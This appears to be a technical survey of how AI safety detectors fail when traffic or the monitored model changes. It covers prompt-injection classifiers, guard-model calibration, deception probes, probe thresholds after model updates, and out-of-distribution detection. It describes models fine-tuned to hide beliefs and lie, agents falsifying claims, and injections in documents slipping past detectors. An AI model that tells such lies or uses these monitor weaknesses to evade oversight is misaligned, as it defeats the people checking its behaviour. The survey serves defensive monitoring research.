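On isolated requests, the AUROC was 0.962, but the false-positive rate was already above 5%, so resetting the threshold to give a 5% rate would not have raised detection. On coding sessions, the same thresholds produced only a ninth of the false positives that the budget allowed.

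The held-out test also changed the comparison between detectors. The language model Kimi K3 served as a judge, with thresholds set the same way as the probe's. On the agent sessions, the probe caught about 20 points more than Kimi K3. On isolated requests, it led by 3 points and had twice as many false positives.

### Prompt injection at a frozen threshold

Biswas (2026, *Confidently Wrong*) ran nearly the whole procedure on detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text to divert a model from its task. He tested three published classifiers: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each, he set the threshold so that 1% of 399 harmless prompts scored above it, then applied it unchanged to other datasets. He did the same with Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model used as a judge, with its probability of answering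 "yes" as the score.

The table shows miss rates at these thresholds. In the last two columns, the attack is an instruction appended to a harmless email or table. Some of these instructions insert scams or misinformation. Others change the model's behaviour without adding harmful content, for example by making it answer in code or another language.

| Detector | Source dataset | Jailbreaks | Harmful text in documents | Hijacks in documents |
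|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 14% | 65% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 53% | 1% | 22% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 84% | 8% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31% | 8% | 47% | 80.5% |

The three classifiers' miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but they were already 53% to 84% on the source dataset, where shift can't be the cause. The larger Prompt-Guard had an AUROC of 0.94 there. If its scores for the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would give 54% misses at 1% false positives, almost exactly what Biswas measured. The 1% budget was too strict for this detector. All four detectors did better on jailbreaks than on the source data, so a new dataset can also be easier.

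False-positive rates also changed. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of harmless documents and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. The larger Prompt-Guard flagged 15% and 19%, and the judge flagged 0.1% and 3%. ProtectAI-v2 missed fewer hijacks than the judge, but only because it flagged so many documents of all kinds. A miss rate at a frozen threshold therefore has to be read together with the false-positive rate on the same kind of text.

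Biswas then reset the classifiers' thresholds to 1% false positives on the harmless documents.

| Detector and attack | AUROC | False positives, frozen | Misses, frozen | Misses after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2, harmful text | 0.444 | 40% | 65% | 98% |
| ProtectAI-v2, hijacks | 0.424 | 40% | 69% | 99% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, harmful text | 0.894 | 15% | 22% | 68% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, hijacks | 0.625 | 15% | 69% | 96% |
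| Prompt-Guard-2 22M, hijacks | 0.585 | 3% | 97% | 100% |

ProtectAI-v2's AUROC on documents is worse than chance, so no threshold would make it useful there. The larger Prompt-Guard still does fairly well at ranking documents with harmful text above those without it, but at a 1% budget it misses two thirds of the harmful ones.

The judge looks like the opposite case. Its AUROC on hijacks was 0.909, but it missed 80.5% of them because its scores on documents were compressed towards zero, which made the threshold from the source dataset too high. Biswas calls this purely an operating-point failure, which a better threshold would fix.

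That probably overstates what a new threshold can do. The judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, well below the 1% allowed, so a lower threshold could catch some more hijacks. But if its scores for harmless documents and hijacks followed bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.909, it would still miss about 67% of hijacks at 1% false positives. Reducing misses to 25% would take about 11% false positives. Biswas does not report the judge's miss rate after resetting the threshold.

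The choice of harmless control examples mattered as much as the choice of attacks. Biswas set the larger Prompt-Guard's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate separately on four harmless datasets. Depending on the dataset, the model missed 22%, 68%, 85% or 100% of the harmful text in documents.

A further experiment suggests that ProtectAI-v2 misses instructions in documents because the ordinary text around them makes the detector score them as harmless. Biswas surrounded innocently worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either a normal document or meaningless padding. At 600 characters, the average score was 0.007 in a normal document and 0.600 in padding. Length alone therefore can't explain the low scores, unlike in the long inputs to the Gemini probes.

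Some missed attacks might not have worked anyway, so Biswas ran the document attacks against two small language models. About 41% succeeded on one and 43% on the other. The attacks the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard let through 53% to 68% of the successful attacks. The documents all came from one source, most were very short, and the instruction was always at the end.

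To predict which datasets the detectors would handle poorly, Biswas also measured how easily a classifier could tell each dataset's attacks from the source attacks. The classifier separated them almost perfectly for every dataset, including the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well, so the measure could not rank the datasets by difficulty.

### Probability calibration and confident misses

A developer may also report that a detector's scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match probabilities: of the inputs that score 0.9, nine in ten are harmful. The cost-based threshold described earlier relies on this property. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups inputs into bins by score:

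ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean score in bin b − share harmful in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of inputs in bin b and N is the total. A low value is compatible with a useless gate. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that gives every message a score of 0 has a calibration error of 0.1%, and it misses everything.

Biswas proves in general that if m of N inputs are attacks that score close to zero, they add at most m/N to the pooled error, however dangerous they are. His test of harmful text in documents had 60 attacks among 838 inputs, so confidently missed attacks could add at most about 7 percentage points to the pooled error. The larger Prompt-Guard had an error of 90.7% on the attacks alone, but its pooled error was 6.2%, which Biswas says would pass a standard audit.

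The 90.7% also needs care, because it is essentially the average distance of the attacks' scores from 1, which can be high even for a perfectly calibrated detector. A detector that could not tell these attacks from harmless documents and gave all 838 inputs a probability of 0.07, the true share of attacks among them, would have zero pooled error and 93% error on attacks. The pooled error correctly describes whether the scores work as probabilities at that base rate, but it isn't evidence about misses, for which an operator needs the miss rate.

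Biswas also reports that the detectors classified missed attacks as harmless with high confidence. He averages one minus the score over the missed attacks and gets between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure. He acknowledges that much of this follows from the thresholds. The larger Prompt-Guard has a threshold of 0.004, so every missed attack scores below that and the average can't be lower than 0.996. The stronger evidence is that missed attacks typically scored below the threshold by a factor of 2 to 30. This limits a cascade, because an attack that scores as low as an ordinary harmless prompt never reaches the second stage.

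Guard models such as Llama Guard are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. Several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge).

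The error also depended heavily on the dataset. The original Llama Guard's error was 9% on one general moderation dataset and 68% on a set of harmful requests. When the same guard classified responses from ten chat models, its error ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%.

A classifier can also make good decisions while its probabilities are poorly calibrated. On prompts with jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. A gate that uses its yes-or-no verdict might work well on such prompts, but one that uses its scores to weigh missed harm against false alarms could set a badly wrong threshold.

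Liu, Huang and colleagues tested ways to correct the probabilities without retraining. Temperature scaling, which worked best for responses, divides every score's log-odds by the same constant to make the model less confident. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so a gate with that threshold makes the same decisions as before. Contextual calibration, which worked best for prompts, estimates the model's built-in bias from an input with no content and subtracts it. This shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. Both methods preserve the order of the inputs, so neither can correct a ranking failure.

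### Deception probes on other kinds of lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect lying by the model itself. The training data were pairs of examples in which the model repeats the same factual statement, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to be deceptive. They set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, and reported that it detected at least 96% of lies.

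That figure depended on how the code set the threshold. The probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens, but the code pooled the individual token scores from all the control responses and took their 99th percentile. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the figure only by doing the same. When they computed one score per response and set the threshold on those scores, detection in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was therefore too low and must have flagged more than 1% of chat responses. This is surprising, because single tokens usually vary more than averages, which would make a pooled threshold too high. Perhaps some short responses had high averages but contributed few tokens to the pool.

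Cooney and colleagues then tested this kind of probe on lies produced in a different way. They fine-tuned models to hold a hidden belief, such as one about the user's gender, and to deny it, then checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they really held it. They trained a new probe and set a new threshold for each model, so the results don't measure how well a probe transfers to an unfamiliar model. They also tested another probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the question "did you lie?", and a detector that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

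The table gives median results, first for lies the model was prompted to tell and then for the trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses that pass, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the highest balanced accuracy any threshold could reach on the trained lies, calculated from their AUROC using the bell-curve model.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted to trained | AUROC, prompted to trained | Best possible on trained lies |
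|---|---|---|---|
| Original deception probe | 0.85 to 0.52 | 0.91 to 0.75 | 0.68 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 to 0.65 | 0.87 to 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 to 0.50 | 0.93 to 0.62 | 0.59 |

The two probes rank trained lies equally well, but their frozen thresholds performed very differently. The "did you lie?" probe's threshold was already close to the best its ranking allows, so nearly all of its loss comes from poor ranking. The original probe fell almost to chance. A better threshold might recover about half of the 33 points it lost, but the rest would require a better probe. Even with a better threshold, the original probe would be of little use under a strict limit of 1% false positives, where the bell curves give a detection rate of about 9% for an AUROC of 0.75.

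Fine-tuning does not explain the original probe's failure. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50, so it apparently doesn't respond to this style of lie. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably did cause that probe's drop. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected those lies for visible signs in that reasoning, which favours such a judge.

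*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider spread across ten deception datasets. On Gemma 2 9B, a probe built to the original recipe had an average AUROC of 0.689. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a falsehood, and 0.374 on questions where the model knows the truth but is under pressure to lie. On those questions, honest answers mostly scored higher than lies, which no single threshold could correct.

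They also trained probes with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. When they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the average AUROC was 0.797. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, averaged 0.721. An operator who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect can count on little more than 0.721.

When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This suggests that the activations contain the information and that the original probe had learned the wrong pattern. But Fomin found that this kind of split overstates performance, because a probe can learn features peculiar to one dataset.

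A larger probe may generalise better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested lie probes on four language models, holding out whole types of lies from training. Making the probes larger helped on the unseen types, but giving them access to more of the models' layers did not always help.

A deception probe can rank lies well above honest statements and still lose much of its detection when a strict threshold moves slightly. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, includes a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. At 1%, it caught 18.9%, although two normal distributions of equal variance with that AUROC would give about 71%. The false-positive rates are per turn, while the detection rates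 are per run. For this probe, a small error in setting the threshold could affect detection as much as a new kind of lie would.

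## Re-testing after the monitored model is updated

A probe's threshold can fail after the monitored model is updated, even if users' prompts stay the same, because the new version produces different activations for them.

### How an update moves the scores

A linear probe gives a prompt with activations x the score w·x + b, where w is the probe's fixed set of weights and b is a constant. If the new model produces x′ instead, the score changes by

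w · (x′ − x).

An update changes a prompt's score only by moving the prompt along w. Moving all prompts by a similar amount in that direction causes only a threshold failure, but moving them by different amounts can also change the order of their scores.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested how well probes still rank unsafe requests above safe ones after the model changes. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The test prompts came from XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). In the models' activations, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed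 by only −0.011 to +0.027.

Tsatsos concludes that operators can reuse probes on successors like these, but his conclusion is about how well the probes rank prompts. A gate also requires its threshold to remain valid. Shire and Kim point out that his transferred probes, at the default threshold, flagged more harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the reasoning models.

### Sixteen public updates

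Shire and Kim directly tested how well a threshold holds up after a model update. They trained probes for harmful prompts on one version of a public model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probes and threshold to a later version, keeping the prompts the same. They covered 16 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 test cells. Each result is an average over five versions of the probe and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into a part that sets the threshold and a part that tests it, so it doesn't depend on one unusual control set.

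False positives at least doubled in 10 cells, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The table shows some of these cells.

| Update | False positives, new ÷ old | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% to 68% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
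| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% to 43% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% to 81% | 0.987 to 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The worst case is the first row, where the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table gives a ratio of 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the individual splits. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in every cell, so an operator who checked only AUROC would have approved all 16 updates.

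Detection rose in all 10 cells where false positives doubled. These gates were operating at a much stricter point than the operator had chosen, but they were no worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The Mistral chat update instead nearly eliminated false positives and halved detection.

The overall false positive rate can also stay acceptable while the rate for some prompts changes a lot. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false positives on the main test set rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often.

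A 5% budget gave fewer large changes, with false positives at least doubling in five cells and falling by more than half in one. Another five cells had at least doubled at 1% but not at 5%. They had only slightly more than doubled or tripled at 1%, and they still rose by 56% to 83% at 5%. A looser budget is therefore not clearly safer, but it does make the measurement less noisy. In seven updates tested on the same dataset, the shift could be distinguished from ordinary variation between control sets in two at a 1% budget and in six at 5%.

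### Two phases that can't be compared

In Shire and Kim's two-phase study, the threshold failed in eight of nine cells in Phase 1 and three of nine in Phase 2. Phase 1 consisted almost entirely of updates from a base model to a chat model, while Phase 2 consisted mostly of updates from one chat model to another. Base-to-chat updates may be riskier, but these results don't establish this.

But the phases also formatted prompts differently. In Phase 1, every model received the bare text. In Phase 2, chat models received it in their usual template, with markers around the user's turn, and the probe averaged only over the user's words. A chat model may process bare text unusually, which could shift its activations even if the update had little effect. The phases also used control sets of different sizes and partly different data, and only Phase 2 selected its updates by a rule fixed in advance.

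Even within Phase 2, the result depends on these choices. In both cells where false positives doubled, the text around the prompt had changed along with the model. When Shire and Kim used probes that read only the last position of the prompt instead of an average over the user's words, false positives doubled in none of the nine cells and fell by more than half in three. These probes also used different layers in some cells, so the reading position may not be the only cause of the difference.

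The pattern may still be real. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission from October 2026 that also found larger threshold shifts after updates to base models than after updates to models that had already been trained further. But 11 failures in 18 cells isn't an estimate of how often updates break thresholds in general.

A more controlled experiment suggests the content of the training data matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same Mistral base model on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 training steps, false-positive rates were typically off target by a factor of about 1.6 with the general data and 10 with the safety data, averaged over layers. Further training did not increase the error. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side the probe classifies as harmful. They ran each combination of dataset and training length only once,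 so the size of the gap is uncertain.

That experiment also shows that activations can shift substantially along w even when they move almost at right angles to it. At the layer examined most closely, 25 training steps on safety data moved the average activation for harmless prompts in a direction whose cosine with w was 0.04. The whole movement was 51 times the typical spread of a single activation, so the part along w was still about twice that spread.

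### Checking the threshold without new labels

An operator who has kept the harmless control prompts can score them with the new model before releasing it. The simplest check is to count how many now reach the threshold. Shire and Kim also propose estimating that share from the mean and standard deviation of the scores. If these were μ₀ and σ₀ with the old model and are μ₁ and σ₁ with the new one, the estimated change in false positives at threshold T is

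[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check raises an alarm if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier bell-curve example, the threshold was 2.33. Suppose an update raises the mean harmless score from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the mean, and 4.8% of harmless prompts exceed it. The ratio is 4.8, so the check raises an alarm. The shift in the mean alone would have put 3.4% of harmless prompts above the threshold, and the wider spread alone would have put 1.7% above it.

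If harmful scores undergo the same shift and stretch, misses fall from 25% to 9% and AUROC stays at 0.98. Most of the failures Shire and Kim report follow this pattern.

Real scores don't follow an exact bell curve, but their mean and spread account for most of the change in false positives. For Phase 2, Shire and Kim predicted in advance that shifting and stretching the old scores to match the new mean and spread would reproduce this change. The method was accurate within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests, compared with 73% when they adjusted only the mean. In the 22 tests where the false positive rate had clearly moved, the figures were 77% and 41%, so an operator shouldn't ignore the spread.

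They compared the checks on 156 combinations of a Phase 1 cell and a model layer. A combination counts as damaged if its false positives at least doubled or at least halved. About two thirds were damaged. The AUROC check raises an alarm if AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or fallen below 0.70. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new distributions of scores on harmless inputs.

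| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.9% | 0% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Count above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |

The AUROC check misses nearly all damaging updates. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises too many false alarms because it also reacts to changes in the middle of the distribution that barely affect the share of scores above the threshold. If one update in five did damage, about 69% of the estimated-rate check's alarms would be correct, compared with 35% for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

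General similarity between the two models doesn't reliably predict whether a threshold will still work either. On a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested, but false positives tripled.

Counting and estimating worked about equally well with 1,000 stored prompts. With only 200, about two prompts exceed a 1% threshold before the update, so the count is very noisy. The estimate uses the mean and standard deviation of all 200, and Shire and Kim found that it was better than the count at ranking damaged cases above undamaged ones. It isn't reliable for every model, though, and for Qwen2.5 it detected only about a third of the few damaged layers.

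None of the checks on harmless prompts can detect an update that lowers scores only on harmful prompts. Shire and Kim deliberately built updates that reduced detection for one category of harm, and some of these passed both the AUROC check and the estimated-rate check. Scoring a stored set of labelled harmful prompts from each category caught the updates that had passed, although the researchers added this test after seeing the results. Operators therefore also need to keep harmful control prompts, sorted by category.

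### Resetting the threshold after an update

Once the operator has scored the stored harmless prompts with the new model, resetting the threshold takes almost no extra work. The new threshold is the score that 1% of them now reach. Shire and Kim tested this in the nine Phase 1 cells, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. After an individual reset with 1,000 prompts, however, the true rate varies around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the same sampling error as in any control set of that size.

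The reset also removes detection gained through the update. In the worst Mistral cell, detection had risen from 40% to 79% after the update, then fell to 35% after the reset. At the same false-positive rate, the probe therefore detected slightly less on the new model than on the old one. In most of the other cells, detection after the reset was close to its original level or above it.

Tehabsim and colleagues' results with curated instructions showed that the stored prompts have to resemble the traffic. A contaminated reference set can also undo a repair, so the operator has to control who can add to the set.

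An operator without stored prompts might set the new threshold to flag the same share of live traffic as the old one. If the old threshold flagged the top 1.7% of all messages, the new one would flag the top 1.7% of messages scored by the new model. This method needs no labels. In Shire and Kim's tests, with 1% harmful traffic before and after the update, it brought the false positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.09%.

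Resetting the threshold to flag the same share of messages fails when the base rate changes. In the bell-curve example with 1% harmful traffic, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1.7% of messages. If harmful traffic grows to 5%, keeping the flag rate at 1.7% raises the threshold to 3.4, because harmful messages take up most of the top 1.7%. Misses then rise from 25% to 66%. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5%, false positives fell to between 0.12% and 0.31%, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%. At a 25% share, the gate caught less than 7% of harmful prompts.

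Another repair leaves the threshold alone and rescales the activations. Before scoring a prompt, Shire and Kim's probes subtract each activation's average and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on a training set that is half harmful. Recomputing these numbers with the new model on the same training set brought the false-positive rate to between 1.0% and 1.7%. Recomputing them on traffic with 1% harmful prompts raised it to between 4.7% and 24%, which was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine cells. The average activations of mostly harmless traffic score much lower for harmfulness than those of a half-harmful set, so subtracting them raises every prompt's score.

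### When the detector itself is retrained

Text classifiers that read only prompts don't depend on the monitored model's activations, but their developers retrain them to catch new attacks, which changes their scores. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a Cisco method that recalibrates the detector at every release by converting its raw scores to a fixed scale based on harmless examples. On this scale, a threshold of 0.3 always corresponds to 1% false positives, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%, so customers can keep their thresholds when the detector changes.

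The method needs many harmless examples. By Berlin's approximation, estimating a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r, with 95% confidence, takes

n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

examples. For a 1% rate and an error of a quarter either way, that is 6,400, and for a 0.1% rate it is 64,000. Berlin tested the scale on a credit card fraud detector, using about 60,000 legitimate transactions to fit it and 139,000 others to check it. The false-positive rate was within 2.3% of its target, in relative terms, for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. At 0.01%, only 13 transactions exceeded the threshold, so that result is much less certain. The test covered one version of one detector. It supports the method of setting the scale, but a sequence of retrained detectors would be a more direct test of its purpose.

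### Updates that damage the ranking

Updating a model can lower a probe's AUROC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on versions of two small chat models modified in 12 ways. Some modifications used quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weights. AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of the tests with quantisation alone, in 43% with LoRA, and in 54% with LoRA on a quantised model. Across all modifications, it dropped by that much in 57% of the tests of probes for personal data and in 8% of the tests of probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes.

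Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs reduced AUROC by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. They don't explain the difference. Duan's probes were trained on at most about 600 prompts and read only the final token, while Shire and Kim's were trained on 3,200 and averaged over tokens. The larger training set and the averaging may have made Shire and Kim's probes more stable.

In Duan's tests, the information a probe uses was usually still in the activations after the update. Retraining the probe on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair needs no new labels. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and feeds the mapped activations to the old probe. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this method recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70.

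That test measures ranking. Shire and Kim tried the same kind of repair in 27 cases and instead measured the false positive rate at the frozen threshold. The rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method of fitting the map, and in 13 with another. An operator who realigns activations should therefore also reset the threshold.

Another approach is to describe each prompt by how its activations relate to those of a fixed set of anchor prompts, because these relations may change less than the activations themselves. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), anchored probes keep more of their performance after updates than standard probes do, but they still occasionally fail to transfer between models.

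In a simulation for *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added noise to the embeddings (lists of activations, scaled to length 1) that a toxicity classifier takes as input. With noise of magnitude 0.028, AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors came with confidence above 0.8, so an operator who tracked only confidence would have had little warning.

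The simulation probably exaggerates the effect of a small update. Sahoo and colleagues equate a magnitude of 0.02 with a rotation of about one degree, but their formula for random noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The total error has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees.

A rotation that large doesn't always ruin a probe. In Tsatsos' experiments, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs moved the activations for individual prompts by 16 to 38 degrees, with almost no loss of AUROC. A likely reason is that real updates move many prompts in similar ways, while independent noise changes the order of their scores. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse after adding the same vector to every embedding. This collapse is hard to explain, because adding the same vector should change every score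 by nearly the same amount. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation.

### A scanner upgrade in breast screening

A fixed threshold can fail in the same way when the equipment that supplies a detector's input changes. In a Scottish breast-screening programme, a commercial AI system scored X-ray images from five machines of the same model, four of which received a software upgrade on different dates. The AI system and its threshold stayed the same throughout, but the share of women it recommended recalling for further tests rose from 8% to 13% per month before the upgrade to 24% to 39% afterwards. The jump at each machine coincided with that machine's upgrade, so a change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation, and the first human reader's recall rates did not show a similar jump.

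The developer set the threshold at 0.27 for the old software version and 0.43 for the new one. A single threshold set on images from both periods would have flagged too few women before the upgrade or too many after it.

Differences between manufacturers have similar effects. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the best threshold for one AI system was 16 on Philips machines, 30 on GE machines and 37 on Siemens machines. Using a separate threshold for each reduced the share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly increased the number of cancers caught. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's system at 12 British screening sites. The trial followed a retrospective study of almost 116,000 mammograms, and it also revealed a distribution shift that required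 a new threshold.

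## Detecting inputs and traffic unlike the control set

Measuring a gate's error rates on new traffic takes labelled examples, which are expensive and often arrive late. Out-of-distribution detection and drift tests work without them. Out-of-distribution detection scores how much a single input differs from those in the detector's training data or control set. Drift tests compare a window of recent traffic with a stored reference sample. Both measure unfamiliarity rather than harm, and both need a threshold, which can fail under shift like any other.

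### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Most of the standard scores come from research on image classifiers. For each input, a classifier computes a raw number zⱼ for each class j, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. With signs chosen so that higher means less familiar, four common scores are:

- Maximum softmax probability: one minus the probability of the most likely class, or 1 − max e^(zⱼ) / Σ e^(zⱼ).
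- Energy: −log Σ e^(zⱼ), which is high when every logit is low.
- Mahalanobis distance: √((h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)), where h is the input's activations, and μ and C are the mean and covariance of the activations for familiar inputs.
- Nearest neighbours: the distance from h to the k-th closest of the stored activations for familiar inputs.

The softmax probability and the energy score can disagree. A two-class detector with logits of 6 and 1 gives the more likely class a probability of 99.3%. Logits of 1 and −4 give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. But the energy rises from −6.0 to −1.0, because the second input gave much weaker evidence for either class.

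Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from familiar inputs, relative to how much those inputs vary in that direction. A difference of 3 units is large where they vary by 1 unit and small where they vary by 10. The method treats familiar inputs as a single bell-shaped cloud. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid that assumption, but the operator has to store the familiar activations and search them for every input.

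### A second threshold with its own control set

Adding a threshold to an unfamiliarity score creates a second gate. The threshold is usually set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which allows a 5% false-positive rate and has the same sampling error as before. Many benchmarks instead report the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. An operator can't set that threshold in advance, because it depends on the unfamiliar examples in the test.

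Conformal calibration can turn any of these scores into a p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the formula

p = (1 + number of control examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of familiar control examples. If a new input is exchangeable with them, the chance that its p-value is at most 5% is at most 5%. As with the conformal thresholds described earlier, this holds only on average over control sets. Bates and colleagues also derive adjusted p-values that hold for most individual control sets, at some cost in detection.

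P-values also let an operator limit the share of flags that are wrong. Given the p-values of m inputs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most αi/m, and flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share of familiar inputs among the flagged ones at or below α, even though all the p-values depend on the same control set.

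This takes many control examples when outliers are rare, because with n control examples no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1). To flag a single outlier among 1,000 messages with α at 10%, the procedure needs a p-value of 0.0001, which takes at least 9,999 control examples. If ten messages are equally extreme, 999 control examples are enough. A flag on an unfamiliar but harmless message also counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't limit the share of flags that fall on harmless messages.

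### Familiar content in a new style

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on image classifiers. It tested them on "near" unfamiliar images, which resemble the familiar categories, and "far" ones, such as textures. The table gives AUROC for the four scores, with familiar images either from CIFAR-10 (ten categories) or from ImageNet (1,000 categories).

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
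|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

No method was best on every dataset. Of these four, nearest neighbours did best on CIFAR-10. On near images from ImageNet, the two simplest scores did better than nearest neighbours, and Mahalanobis distance was little better than chance.

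Zhang and colleagues then added familiar categories in new styles, such as blurred photographs and drawings of dogs, and counted them as familiar. AUROC on near images fell by more than 10% for most methods, and from 0.76 to 0.61 for maximum softmax probability. Under the bell-curve model, a threshold reset to pass 95% of familiar images would catch about 10% of the unfamiliar ones, down from 26%. An operator who kept the old threshold would instead see more false flags on the blurred photographs and drawings.

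Earlier detectors may have succeeded largely by detecting style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a score based only on low-level image statistics was nearly perfect on a classic benchmark that uses handwritten digits, even though the score ignores what the images show. Newer methods have reduced the problem but not solved it. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a test in which the style of every familiar image was changed. Fourteen earlier detectors had false-positive rates of 79% to 98%, and the best new one had a rate of 56%.

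Whether a flag on a restyled image is a mistake depends on the detector's purpose. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes new-class detection, where a drawing of a dog always counts as familiar, from failure detection, where it counts as familiar only if the classifier still classifies it correctly. A safety gate needs something closer to failure detection, which would flag a harmless question in an unusual dialect only if the gate is likely to misclassify it.

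### Detectors trained only on safe data

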